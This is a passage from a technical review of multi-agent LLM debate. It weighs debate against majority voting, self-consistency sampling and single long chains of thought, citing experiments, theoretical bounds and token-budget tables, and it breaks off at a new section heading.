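The model's largest omission is the content of the responses. A careful derivation and a bare guess each add 1 to an answer's weight. But the usual argument for debate is that an agent can read a derivation and see that it is correct. The theorem assumes that agents don't try to do this, so it can't show that they fail at it.

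Choi and colleagues prove the martingale result only for copies of one model that all read one another, and they show that it can fail when agents are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that it need not hold for creative writing, where there is no fixed list of answers to count and quality varies continuously. Choi and colleagues also tested debate on summaries of 30 news articles. The best agent's word-overlap score against a reference summary was 27.6 alone and 28.3 after three exchanges, but 30 articles are too few to support a firm conclusion.

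A separate theorem guarantees a minimum accuracy for voting, but only for teams far larger than those in the experiments. It requires more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. For four options and a lead of 0.2, that means more than 100 agents. Even with 400, the theorem guarantees only 63 per cent accuracy.

For small teams, Choi and colleagues prove a version that applies when each agent is right with probability p above one half. A vote over N agents is then right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For five agents who are each right 60 per cent of the time, this guarantees an accuracy of at least 9.5 per cent, while the exact figure for a two-way question is 68.3 per cent. The theorem is correct, but its bound is too loose to be informative for a team of five, so the exact binomial calculation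 is a better guide.

### Was the first exchange harmful?

Choi and colleagues' martingale model predicts that debate won't change the average agent's accuracy. As evidence, they plot that accuracy over five exchanges and describe the lines as essentially flat. But the plot starts after the first exchange, and most of the change happens before that. The average Qwen agent's accuracy fell from 81.4 per cent alone to 54.0 after one exchange on arithmetic, and from 87.1 to 77.4 on GSM8K. Llama agents' accuracy fell by about 10 points on arithmetic and 8 on GSM8K.

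The prediction is more accurate on the multiple-choice benchmarks, where the average Qwen agent's accuracy changed by less than 2 points on all five. Llama's changes ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 6.2. Choi and colleagues also tested the prediction more directly on formal logic by repeating the next step of a debate five times from the same starting point. The average result was within 2.3 points of the starting accuracy in all six cases. However, the average Qwen agent's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4 per cent after the first exchange to 40.5 after the fifth.

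The losses on maths may be due more to cut-off responses than to persuasion. Choi and colleagues limited every response to 512 tokens, and an agent that comments on four other solutions before solving the problem may never reach its final answer. After two exchanges on arithmetic, the average agent was right 48.8 per cent of the time, but the vote was right on 76.0 per cent of questions. If agents had persuaded one another of the same wrong answers, the vote would have been less accurate too, as the nearly equal figures for agents and vote on professional medicine suggest. A gap this wide is more likely if many responses had no readable answer and the vote ignored them.

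Debate's measured advantage over voting depends on how the program extracts answers. With the extraction method from the original debate study, Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents scored 66.2 per cent alone on GSM8K, 67.0 with a vote and 75.3 after debate. When agents were told to put the final answer in a fixed format, the scores became 87.1, 94.0 and 88.7. Debate therefore led the vote by 8 points with the first method but trailed it by 5 with the second. The first exchange lowered measured accuracy on maths, but a rerun with a higher token limit would be needed to tell whether it made the reasoning worse.

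### Which answers change

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared the vote before and after debate within the same runs. They tested ten three-agent teams drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K, with 100 questions per task and five repetitions. After two exchanges, the vote was less accurate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA, and more accurate in the other 9.

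Three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a point on each task, about as the martingale predicts. Three copies of Llama lost 3 to 4 points on each. A team of one Llama and two Mistral agents had the largest fall, from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent on MMLU. Three Mistral agents ended at 24.4 per cent on the same test, which is what guessing would give, so unreadable answers may have contributed there too.

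Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers and found that agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This is partly because many answers were right to begin with. If 80 per cent of answers start out right, and right and wrong answers are equally likely to flip, harmful changes will outnumber helpful ones four to one.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues see this as a sign of social influence, but sensibly counting the agents' answers would produce the same pattern. An agent that is alone in its answer has some reason to think it is wrong, and following that reason will sometimes lead it to give up a right answer. When Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, harmful changes did not become noticeably rarer, and in many cases they became more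 common.

Zhang and colleagues compared each debate method with a single directly prompted agent, counting how many of the agent's wrong answers the method corrected and how many of its right answers the method got wrong. Multi-Persona, ChatEval and AgentVerse did both often, and the original debate method and Exchange-of-Thought did both less. Some of these changes would have happened without debate, because the single agent's answers came from a separate run with a different prompt.

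One of their transcripts shows how an exchange can reverse a vote without any agent finding an error. The question asks for "the feeling of one having fun". Two agents chose pleasure and one chose laughter, which isn't a feeling. In the second pass, the two switched to laughter because it is a more direct expression of fun, and the third switched to pleasure because it is the broader concept. The vote went from 2–1 for pleasure to 2–1 for laughter.

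Ferreira and colleagues have the best evidence that exchanges between agents correct mistakes. In their debates, answers changed from wrong to right in 7.6 per cent of agent–question pairs and from right to wrong in 4.0 per cent. Teams of different models overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong initial majorities and teams of copies of one model overturned 42.9 per cent, whereas agents that only adopted the majority answer would have overturned none.

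The 63.7 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because fresh samples overturn majorities too. On the two-way question with 60 per cent accuracy, replacing three responses with three new ones would overturn 64.8 per cent of wrong majorities and 35.2 per cent of right ones, leaving accuracy unchanged. In the ten mixed teams for which Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of passes, the first vote was wrong on 15.4 per cent of questions. Correcting 63.7 per cent of those would have added almost 10 points to accuracy, but it rose by only 2.8 after two exchanges. If these teams were typical, either many wrong majorities were replaced by other wrong answers, or the exchanges overturned many right ones.

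Still, more answers improved than got worse in these debates, so the martingale model underestimated their final accuracy, whereas it overestimated accuracy for most of Wynn and colleagues' teams. But using the same budget for extra independent samples worked at least as well as debate.

### What would break the martingale

Belief in the right answer rises on average if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. This would happen if agents recognised better arguments, but they would have to be fairly good at it. In the three-agent example, suppose each right response adds 1.5 to an answer's weight and each wrong response adds 1. The average belief then rises from 0.600 to 0.635, and the second vote is right 68.8 per cent of the time, barely more than the 68.3 per cent for a vote among six independent responses.

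Zhu and colleagues get this kind of weighting from confidence. If agents report their confidence, and confidence correlates with being right, the expected belief in the right answer rises instead of staying level. Making the first answers more diverse improves the starting point but leaves the exchange neutral. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to the model, meaning an agent's own assessment of what it has read, and trains agents so that the critique favours the right answer. Confidence weighting and private critique both need a signal that tracks the truth, but a model is often confident on the hard questions where its most common answer is wrong.

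An outside checker, such as a program that runs code against tests, gives a more reliable signal of which response is right. At 60 per cent accuracy, at least one of three independent responses is right 93.6 per cent of the time, and a perfect checker would find it. But the same checker can also pick from independent samples, so the exchange between agents deserves credit only if they use the checker's feedback, or one another's failed attempts, to write something better than a fresh sample.

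Choi and colleagues used the answer key to estimate how much a perfect signal of correctness would improve debate. In their oracle variant, an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. After five exchanges, Qwen averaged 82.9 per cent, 6 points above the vote, and accuracy on formal logic was 68.3 per cent, compared with 50.0 in ordinary debate. They report that this variant always beats the vote by a large margin, but on arithmetic it scored 94 per cent and the vote scored 99. That could happen if agents abandoned right answers in the first exchange, before any were locked, or if agents with different wrong answers settled on the same one.

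Their two practical variants use the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous majority. In the other, an agent adopts the previous majority's answer with a probability of 30 per cent. After two exchanges, both variants averaged about 76 per cent, compared with about 73 for ordinary debate. This was just below the 76.9 per cent that voting achieved before any exchange.

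## Would one agent that thinks longer do as well?

On questions that require combining several facts, one agent with a long chain of thought usually does at least as well as a team with the same limit on thinking tokens. Teams did better under very small limits, and debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on one benchmark at every limit. A single long chain also works as a baseline when answers can't be counted, as a vote requires.

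### Longer attempts or more of them

*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) distinguishes sequential scaling, where a model keeps refining one answer, from parallel scaling, where it samples several answers independently. A long chain of thought is also sequential, since later steps can build on earlier ones or correct them. But a chain that starts from a wrong assumption may never drop it, whereas a new sample starts afresh.

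The better choice depends partly on how many tokens a solution needs. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, capped the length of a single agent's responses and measured its accuracy at each cap. Accuracy was near zero when the cap was too short for a solution, rose steeply around the typical length, and then levelled off. They fitted the curve

accuracy = p_max × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

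where g is the cap in tokens, p_max is the accuracy with unlimited room, and κ sets the steepness. The constant g₀ can be read as the median length of a solution.

Suppose p_max is 80 per cent, g₀ is 300 tokens and κ is 4, and the question has two possible answers. With a budget of 900 tokens, one chain is right 79 per cent of the time. If the budget is split into three independent chains of 300 tokens, each chain finishes only half the time, and a vote among the finished ones is right 71 per cent of the time. With 2,700 tokens, one chain is right 80 per cent of the time and a vote over three chains of 900 tokens is right 89 per cent of the time. Lengthening a chain helps more until it can finish, and adding chains helps more after that. However, the curve comes from five ordinary instruction-tuned models. A model trained to reason may use the extra tokens to check its work, so its accuracy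 could keep rising at longer lengths.

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its answer is a less reliable way to use extra compute. Wunderlich and colleagues found that this method scored lower than a single chain of thought on MMLU-Pro, despite using more compute. Across all the methods they tried, extra compute helped most on difficult questions. Using 15 to 20 times the compute of one chain of thought added 9.0 percentage points on questions the model rarely got right and 2.2 points on questions it usually got right.

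### One agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela tested one agent and five team designs on FRAMES and on MuSiQue questions that require four linked facts. They used Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and the Flash and Pro versions of Gemini 2.5. Each team divided the single agent's thinking limit among its members:

- In the sequential team, a planner breaks the question into steps, workers carry them out in order, and another agent writes the final answer.
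- The subtask team splits the question into parts that workers solve in parallel.
- The role team has two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic, all of whom get the whole question.
- In the debate, two agents answer and criticise each other's answers, and a judge picks one.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

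| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Debate | Roles | Ensemble | Subtasks | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 28.0 | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 33.3 | 36.9 | 37.9 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 38.9 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.7 | 41.1 | 39.6 | 38.6 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 39.9 | 38.7 |

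At 1,000 tokens, the single agent beat debate in seven of the eight combinations. At 10,000 tokens, it was ahead in all four with open-weight models and behind in all four with Gemini. But the limit was a cap, and with Gemini the reported number of thinking tokens was 2.5 to 4.5 times as high for debate as for the single agent. The Gemini results therefore don't show that debate wins at equal compute.

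The same problem inflates debate's 8-point lead at 100 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for three-fifths of that lead, and its debates had nearly four times as many reported thinking tokens as its single agent. Without that model, the lead is about 4 points. Tran and Kiela set the 100-token limit aside because it is too low for useful reasoning in either system.

Debate's strongest results against the single agent came with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate led by 3 to 10 points at all six token limits. The single agent may have trailed partly because it stopped thinking too early. Tran and Kiela tried a prompt that told it to compare several interpretations of the question before answering. At 2,000 tokens, the prompt raised the single agent's accuracy from 41.2 to 44.9 per cent, level with debate's 44.8. At 5,000 tokens, the single agent reached 45.5 per cent with the prompt, against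 47.0 for debate. At 1,000 tokens, the prompt made almost no difference.

Small gaps in these results deserve little weight. The MuSiQue test had 1,175 questions, which gives a margin of error of about ±2.8 points for an accuracy of 42 per cent. The published confidence intervals are often much narrower than that, and a few don't contain the score they belong to. The evidence for the single agent's lead over the sequential team is stronger. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. On those 72, the team's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. On the other 124, the team seems to have drifted away from the question.

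The gap between the single agent and the sequential team also shrank with newer models. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 2 Flash scored 34.7 per cent alone and 30.8 per cent as a sequential team, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1 per cent alone and 48.9 per cent as a team.

The agents in this study's debate also exchanged unusually little information. The prompts told them to output only their final answers, so neither could read the other's reasoning. The published template for the critique contains the opponent's answer but not the question. Unless the program also kept the earlier conversation in the prompt, the critic had to judge an answer without seeing the question. These results are therefore weaker evidence about debates in which agents exchange full solutions.

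### What sampling still adds

Tran and Kiela did not run a plain majority vote, so their study can't show whether one long chain beats several shorter ones whose answers are counted by a program. Their closest test is the ensemble, in which a model picks the winning answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES at the highest limit, the ensemble scored 71.9 per cent and the single agent 69.2. Sampling therefore improved the score slightly but used nearly four times as many reported thinking tokens.

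*Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Loo, 2025) tested self-consistency on newer models, the Gemini 2.5 family. It compared a single chain of thought with answers pooled from different numbers of samples. On HotpotQA and MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the gains tapered off after a moderate number of samples, as they had for older models. Larger models improved more steadily as the number of samples grew.

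How much sampling can add also depends on the benchmark. A model that answers 95 per cent of the questions correctly can gain at most 5 percentage points. Voting may add little on questions that require recalling facts, because a model that lacks a fact will probably lack it in every sample. For a reasoning model, it makes sense to let one chain finish first, then test on some examples from the actual task whether a few more chains help.

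### Damaging the agent's thoughts

Tran and Kiela expected teams to become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of its context. To test this, they had Qwen3-30B write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each MuSiQue question and then damaged that reasoning. A program deleted words, masked them, replaced tokens with random ones or inserted irrelevant sentences. The model then had to answer the intact question from the damaged text. The table shows the results for random replacement.

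| Share of thinking tokens replaced | One agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% | 20.0 | 22.5 |

The team also outscored the single agent, 23.1 to 22.0, when the program masked 70 per cent of the words. The single agent still scored higher with the heaviest deletion and with inserted sentences.

The team overtook the single agent because the single agent's accuracy fell, while the team's barely changed. With 70 per cent of its thoughts replaced, the single agent scored the same as it had with a limit of 100 thinking tokens, where the sequential team had also been about 2 points ahead. The damage may therefore have made the thinking useless. The team's workers also wrote out the result of each step, and this text was not damaged and did not count towards the thinking limit. The experiment supports only the claim that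 written intermediate results protect against corrupted reasoning. It does not test long or misleading source documents.

### Does passing messages lose information?

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, including its reasoning so far, and M the messages that a team passes on. They assume that M depends only on C and on chance. The *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, then gives

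I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The reasoning is simple. Anyone who has C could generate the messages from it and then apply whatever rule the team uses, so the best possible predictor that sees C makes no more errors than the best one that sees only M.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so writing them down adds no information, but it still greatly helps someone who has to name the smaller factor. If the same argument held for real models, a chain of thought would be useless, because a model writes it using only the question and randomness.

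Real teams also don't fit the assumption about M. Their agents reason for themselves instead of summarising a single agent's reasoning, so their messages are not a function of that agent's context. In all five of Tran and Kiela's designs, the final agent sees the question as well as the messages. It has at least as much information as an agent that starts with the question alone, and whether it does better depends on whether it can use the messages well.

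Tran and Kiela recognise that real models use their context imperfectly, and show that the inequality no longer favours the single agent once its context is degraded enough. This qualification is fair, but it makes the theory compatible with either side winning, so their measurements are much better evidence for the single agent than the theorem is.

### Ten agents that revise alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, kept the number of agents and passes fixed and changed what the agents read. Ten copies of a small model answered each question, revised their answers in two further passes, and voted. In the debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasoning. In a second condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in a third, each saw only its own previous answer. The paper calls the third condition self-correction,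 but it still involves ten agents that write thirty responses in total and vote. A separate test gave one agent a length limit ten times as high for a single response and told it to check its work.

The tests were GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

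| Test and model | One short response | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone | One longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 43.5 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 18.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 40.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
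| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 46.7 |

Agents that revised alone did better than debaters in all six cases, and debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many total tokens. In five of the six, agents also did better with solutions to unrelated problems than with real messages. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated solutions may have helped by serving as worked examples, so they aren't pure noise. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute a gain to the content of the messages.

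A single longer response beat debate in four of the six cases while using less than a tenth of the tokens. The clear exception is Qwen on GSM-Hard, where debate scored 15 points higher. But the longer response used only 630 tokens in that case, against 18,240 for debate, so the result doesn't show what one agent could do with the same compute.

Voting can't explain most of the gain for Qwen on GSM-Hard. In the first pass, at least one of the ten agents was right on only 39.7 per cent of questions, so no vote over those answers could have scored higher. After two passes of solitary revision, the vote scored 61.0 per cent. The prompts may be responsible, because the first one asked for at most four lines and the revision prompt did not. If so, much of the apparent benefit of revision comes from letting the model write more, and a better first prompt might have captured it.

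Only Qwen's GSM-Hard result comes from a large test, with 1,017 questions. The other tests used 100 questions each, repeated three times, and the differences between debate and solitary revision for Llama were not statistically significant. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 6 points lower with debate at a temperature of 0.4 but 1.7 points higher at 0.7, and that lead was not significant either.

### When reading leaves less room to think

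Nguyen and colleagues developed a theory for agents that must fit reading and writing into a fixed window of W tokens. Suppose there are n agents, the question and instructions take q tokens, and each message takes m. A debater who reads the latest message from every other agent has W − q − (n − 1)m tokens left for thinking, while an independent sample has W − q. The theory assumes that all agents are equally able, their errors are equally correlated, and accuracy follows the curve described earlier.

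Let φ be the share of its maximum accuracy that an agent reaches with the room it has. If reading raises that maximum by Δ, debate can beat a vote with the same number of agents only when

Δ × φ(debater's room) > p_max × [φ(sample's room) − φ(debater's room)]

The left side is the benefit of reading, and the right side is the accuracy lost by having less room. In the earlier example, the maximum was 80 per cent and the median solution was 300 tokens. Suppose also that five agents exchange messages of 150 tokens and that q is 200. In a window of 1,200 tokens, a sample has room for 1,000 tokens and a debater for 400. Reading would have to raise the maximum by more than 24 points, which is impossible because that would take it above 100 per cent. In a window of 2,200 tokens, a gain of about 0.1 points would be enough.

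Tests with five open-weight models on four benchmarks showed the same pattern. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93 per cent of 980 combinations of model, task, window and team size. It was significantly better in 57 per cent, while debate was significantly better in 0.5 per cent. Self-consistency's lead was 42 points at 1,200 tokens, or 14 after excluding cases where debaters had almost no room to write, and it fell below 1 point by 6,000 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether reading another agent's message raised maximum accuracy and found no reliable increase, much as the martingale result would suggest.

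The large losses therefore come from assuming that messages and reasoning share a small context window. When each agent can read the messages without losing room to reason, the theory no longer predicts a collapse as the team grows. Modern context windows usually have enough room for short messages, although debates that pass on full reasoning can still fill them.

### When a tree of agents should win

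Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, ask when many weak agents beat one stronger agent with the same total budget. They mainly study questions with two possible answers and measure *bias*, which is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 55 per cent is a bias of 0.10. They assume that a single agent's bias grows as its compute to the power β. The team is a tree in which groups of b agents vote and pass the result up to the next layer.

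As long as the bias is small, each layer multiplies it by roughly

α = γ × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × f]

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors and f is the gain from an independent vote, which is 1.5 for groups of three. The factor γ measures how reliably messages arrive, with 1 meaning perfectly. Each layer also multiplies the number of agents, and so roughly the compute, by b. The tree therefore gains more from extra budget than the single agent does when α > b^β.

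For groups of three with a correlation of 0.2 and a γ of 0.9, meaning 5 per cent of votes flip in transmission, α is 1.26. Tripling a single agent's compute multiplies its bias by 1.12 if β is 0.1, so the tree does better, but by 1.39 if β is 0.3, so the single agent does better. If 15 per cent of votes flip, α falls to 0.98, and every additional layer brings the team closer to random guessing.

Liu and colleagues checked these predictions only in synthetic simulations, so the values of β, ρ and γ for real teams are still unknown. Their theory also supports plain voting more than its emphasis on trees suggests. They count self-consistency sampling as one way for a single agent to use its compute. With weak, independent votes, the bias of a simple majority vote grows roughly as the square root of the number of votes, so β is about 0.5. A tree of majority votes can't reach that rate even with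 perfect messages. Trees are useful in the theory because a model that reads all the messages would run out of context, but a program that counts short answers has no such limit.

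## Do different models, roles or debate rules change the result?

Mixing different models often raises accuracy, but a vote over independent answers from those models usually raises it about as much. Giving agents unusual personalities mostly lowers accuracy. Multi-agent methods do best when a model reads several independent answers and writes a new one, or when different models debate only if they disagree. These gains are mostly small, and each has at least one simpler explanation that hasn't been ruled out.

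There is good reason to expect mixed teams to do better than copies of one model. Copies miss mostly the same questions, and a model trained on different data may answer some of those correctly.

### Better than the average of two models

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call Heter-MAD. It takes an existing debate method and changes only the model, picking GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random for each agent response. The table shows average accuracy (%) across nine benchmarks.

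| Debate method | Llama only | GPT-4o-mini only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | 69.9 | 74.3 | 76.7 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 66.5 | 73.4 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 69.6 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 68.4 | 75.7 | 74.0 |

Mixing two models reportedly improved the original debate's score by 6.4 per cent in relative terms, and the mixed debate beat a chain of thought by 5.8 per cent. Both figures use the average of the two models as the baseline, although anyone who can run both models could run only the better one. Compared with a debate using only GPT-4o-mini, mixing raised the score by 2.4 percentage points. It lowered AgentVerse's score by 1.7 points.

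GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two models, averages 77.0 per cent across its nine chain-of-thought scores. That is slightly above the best mixed debate in the table, although chain-of-thought uses one call and the debate between the two models uses six.

Mixed debate did better when Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to reason step by step, which the original debate prompts lack. In this experiment, reported in an appendix, the averages rose to 78.2 for GPT-4o-mini debating copies of itself and 79.3 for the mixed team. On the seven benchmarks where voting applies, the mixed team averaged 82.1 and GPT-4o-mini's self-consistency vote averaged 80.4. The mixed team led on six of the seven, including MMLU, where it led by 5 points. Same-model debate averaged 80.5 on those benchmarks, almost the same as the vote, so the mixed team's lead seems to come from the second model.

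The improvement over self-consistency is real, but it doesn't show that debate was necessary. The missing control is a roster vote, meaning a vote over independent responses from the same models, for example three from each. Zhang and colleagues found that mixed debate gained most on questions that only one of the two models could solve by debating copies of itself. A roster vote can gain on those questions too. If GPT-4o-mini gives the right answer three times and Llama gives three different wrong ones, the right answer wins without any discussion.

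### Eighty teams against their own votes

Ferreira and colleagues ran that control on 80 teams of three different models. They sorted 19 open-weight models into strong, middling and weak groups by individual accuracy, then formed eight teams for each possible combination of groups. No team contained two models of the same generation from the same vendor. Each team debated for three passes, and the roster vote took three independent responses from each member, so both methods used nine responses.

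Debate averaged 88.4 per cent over four tasks, and the roster vote averaged 89.4. The difference was 1.04 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.52 to 1.61. Repeating the experiment on different questions gave a difference of 0.93 points. Debate scored higher in only 83 of the 320 combinations of team and task. The vote was ahead on arithmetic, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and level with debate on MMLU.

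| Team members | Debate | Roster vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Three middling | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| One middling, two weak | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Three weak | 75.6 | 76.7 |

A team's accuracy depends mainly on how good its models are. Debate was significantly ahead only for teams of three strong models, where it led by 0.44 points.

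Mixing models does help weaker ones considerably. In 19 combinations of team and task, a debate among weak or middling models was at least 10 points more accurate than its best member alone. In these cases, debate gained 13.5 points on average and the roster vote gained 16.4. The vote gained more even though the selection favoured debate, since Ferreira and colleagues had picked cases in which debate did well.

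Debate did better in larger teams. With five agents drawn from four models, so that one model was used twice, it tied with a vote over 15 responses. When the duplicated model was the weakest, debate won by 2.8 points on MMLU, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.6. This was the only significant win among 20 comparisons by team type and task, so the result needs to be replicated. A plausible reason for it is that the weakest model casts six of the 15 votes, whereas in a debate its two copies can adopt a stronger agent's answer.

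A vote can also give weak models less influence. Ferreira and colleagues tried weighting each vote by

log[p(K − 1) / (1 − p)]

where p is the model's accuracy alone and K is the number of options. On a four-option question, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.5, and one that is right 40 per cent of the time gets 0.7. Weighted this way, the vote beat the three-model debates by 1.11 points and the five-agent debates by 0.51. The second figure pools four tasks, so debate may still have an advantage on MMLU. The weights also require questions with known answers, which a debate does not.

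The weighting rule has to account for the number of answer options. The formula log[p / (1 − p)] does not, so it gives the model with 40 per cent accuracy a negative weight. That model's vote then counts against its own answer, even though it does better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Voting with these weights did worse than an unweighted majority vote.

These results show how much of a mixed team's gain can come from the roster alone. But they come from small models and one debate design, and the pruned debate in *Beyond Solo and Consistency* beat its roster vote.

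### What personas change

Roles are an easier way to add variety, since a prompt can give copies of one model different characters. ChatEval's agents beat a single judge only when they had different roles. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether personas help debate in general, and whether more varied personas help more. They wrote 50 deliberately unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and assigned three to each team.

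To choose teams, the researchers measured how similarly a model represents each persona internally. They gave the model a sentence such as "You are a Zen master", converted its internal state to a list of numbers, and calculated the similarity s between every two personas. For two personas, the diversity score is 1 − s², which is zero if the representations are identical and one if they have nothing in common. For three, it is the determinant of the table of similarities, which extends the two-persona formula. Each of 23 models then ran debates with 11 teams, from the least to the most varied trio.

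Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, compared with debate without personas. More varied trios did somewhat better, regaining 2.9 points on MMLU. Even the most varied trios scored below debate without personas, with 88.5 against 91.2 per cent on GSM8K, 75.2 against 76.5 on MMLU and 73.9 against 78.3 on CommonsenseQA. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that playing any character makes small models less accurate, a loss they call a "persona tax", and that variety reduces it slightly.

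The evidence that these personas hurt performance is fairly strong, although one model had an outsized effect. Ministral-3-8B fell from 72 to 39 per cent on CommonsenseQA with its most varied trio of personas, which accounts for about a third of the average loss on that benchmark. The evidence about diversity is weaker. More varied personas did not make the agents disagree more in their first answers, so the experiment can't show whether a wider spread of answers would help debate.

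Stronger models lost less. Llama-4-Scout, the largest in the pool, even beat its matched vote when it debated with varied personas, by 87 to 83 per cent on MMLU and 91 to 89 per cent on CommonsenseQA. Each task had 100 questions, so those leads are four questions and two questions. The experiment didn't include roles that suit the task, such as an agent that checks each calculation. Testing such roles would require a vote among agents that have the roles but don't talk to each other, a control that ChatEval lacked.

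### One model in every role

In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, debate and mixture-of-agents beat voting at equal estimated run time even though every role used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, a single chain of thought scored 64.3 per cent. The best self-consistency vote, with ten samples, scored 68.7, and the best debate, with four agents and two passes, scored 70.0. The best mixture-of-agents scored 71.4. It used 16 responses, with three layers of five and a final call that merged the last five.

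Every agent is the same model, so the self-consistency vote is already a vote across the roster of agents. It remains unclear whether the leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points are real differences or due to chance.

With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. All the methods answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise than if each had answered a separate set. With separate sets, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 2.0 points, and even the larger lead of 2.7 could easily be chance. With the same questions, if the mixture and the vote differed in whether they were right on 15 per cent of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points. The lead of 2.7 would then be statistically significant, but a lead of 1.3 would not. Wunderlich and colleagues give margins of error for the individual scores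 but not for the differences.

The multi-agent methods also had more chances to score high, since most of the 34 configurations were debates or mixtures. If ten configurations had the same true accuracy and independent errors of 1.4 points, the highest score would be about 2.2 points too high on average. With three configurations, it would be about 1.2 points too high. The distortion should be smaller here because the configurations were tested on the same questions, so their errors are partly shared. It could still explain much of debate's lead, but it explains the mixture's lead less easily, since mixtures were generally more efficient than votes and also did well on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

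Measuring compute by estimated run time favours methods that read a lot of tokens. With a 200-token question and 300-token responses, the 16-response mixture would process 24,500 tokens, enough for 49 independent samples. But the vote's accuracy had levelled off at about ten samples, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped it much. The mixture's win is therefore harder to dismiss than most wins that depend on how compute is measured.

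A much smaller mixture, with three independent responses and a fourth that merged them, did nearly as well. Its accuracy was 70.1 per cent, above the best vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this simple baseline for free-form output. The large mixture used four times as many responses and scored 1.3 points higher. If the advantage is real, most of it comes from letting a model read a few independent answers once, and little from repeated exchange.

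Mixing model sizes lowered accuracy. Wunderlich and colleagues replaced some of the five 70-billion-parameter models in each layer with the 8-billion-parameter version, while a large model still wrote the final answer. Accuracy fell from 71.4 per cent to 70.8 with one small model, 67.5 with two, 65.7 with three, 60.6 with four and 52.9 with five. A mixture of three large models with two fewer layers scored 70.1, higher than the 67.5 for three large and two small models. Using a small model to write the final answer did less damage, with a score of 69.6. Merging answers evidently can't make up for poor ones in the earlier layers.

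The small and large models come from the same family, so the small one probably knew little that the large one didn't. These losses are therefore weaker evidence about mixing equally good models from different companies. The models were not trained to reason at length, and the rankings could change for models that are.

### Changing what the debaters want

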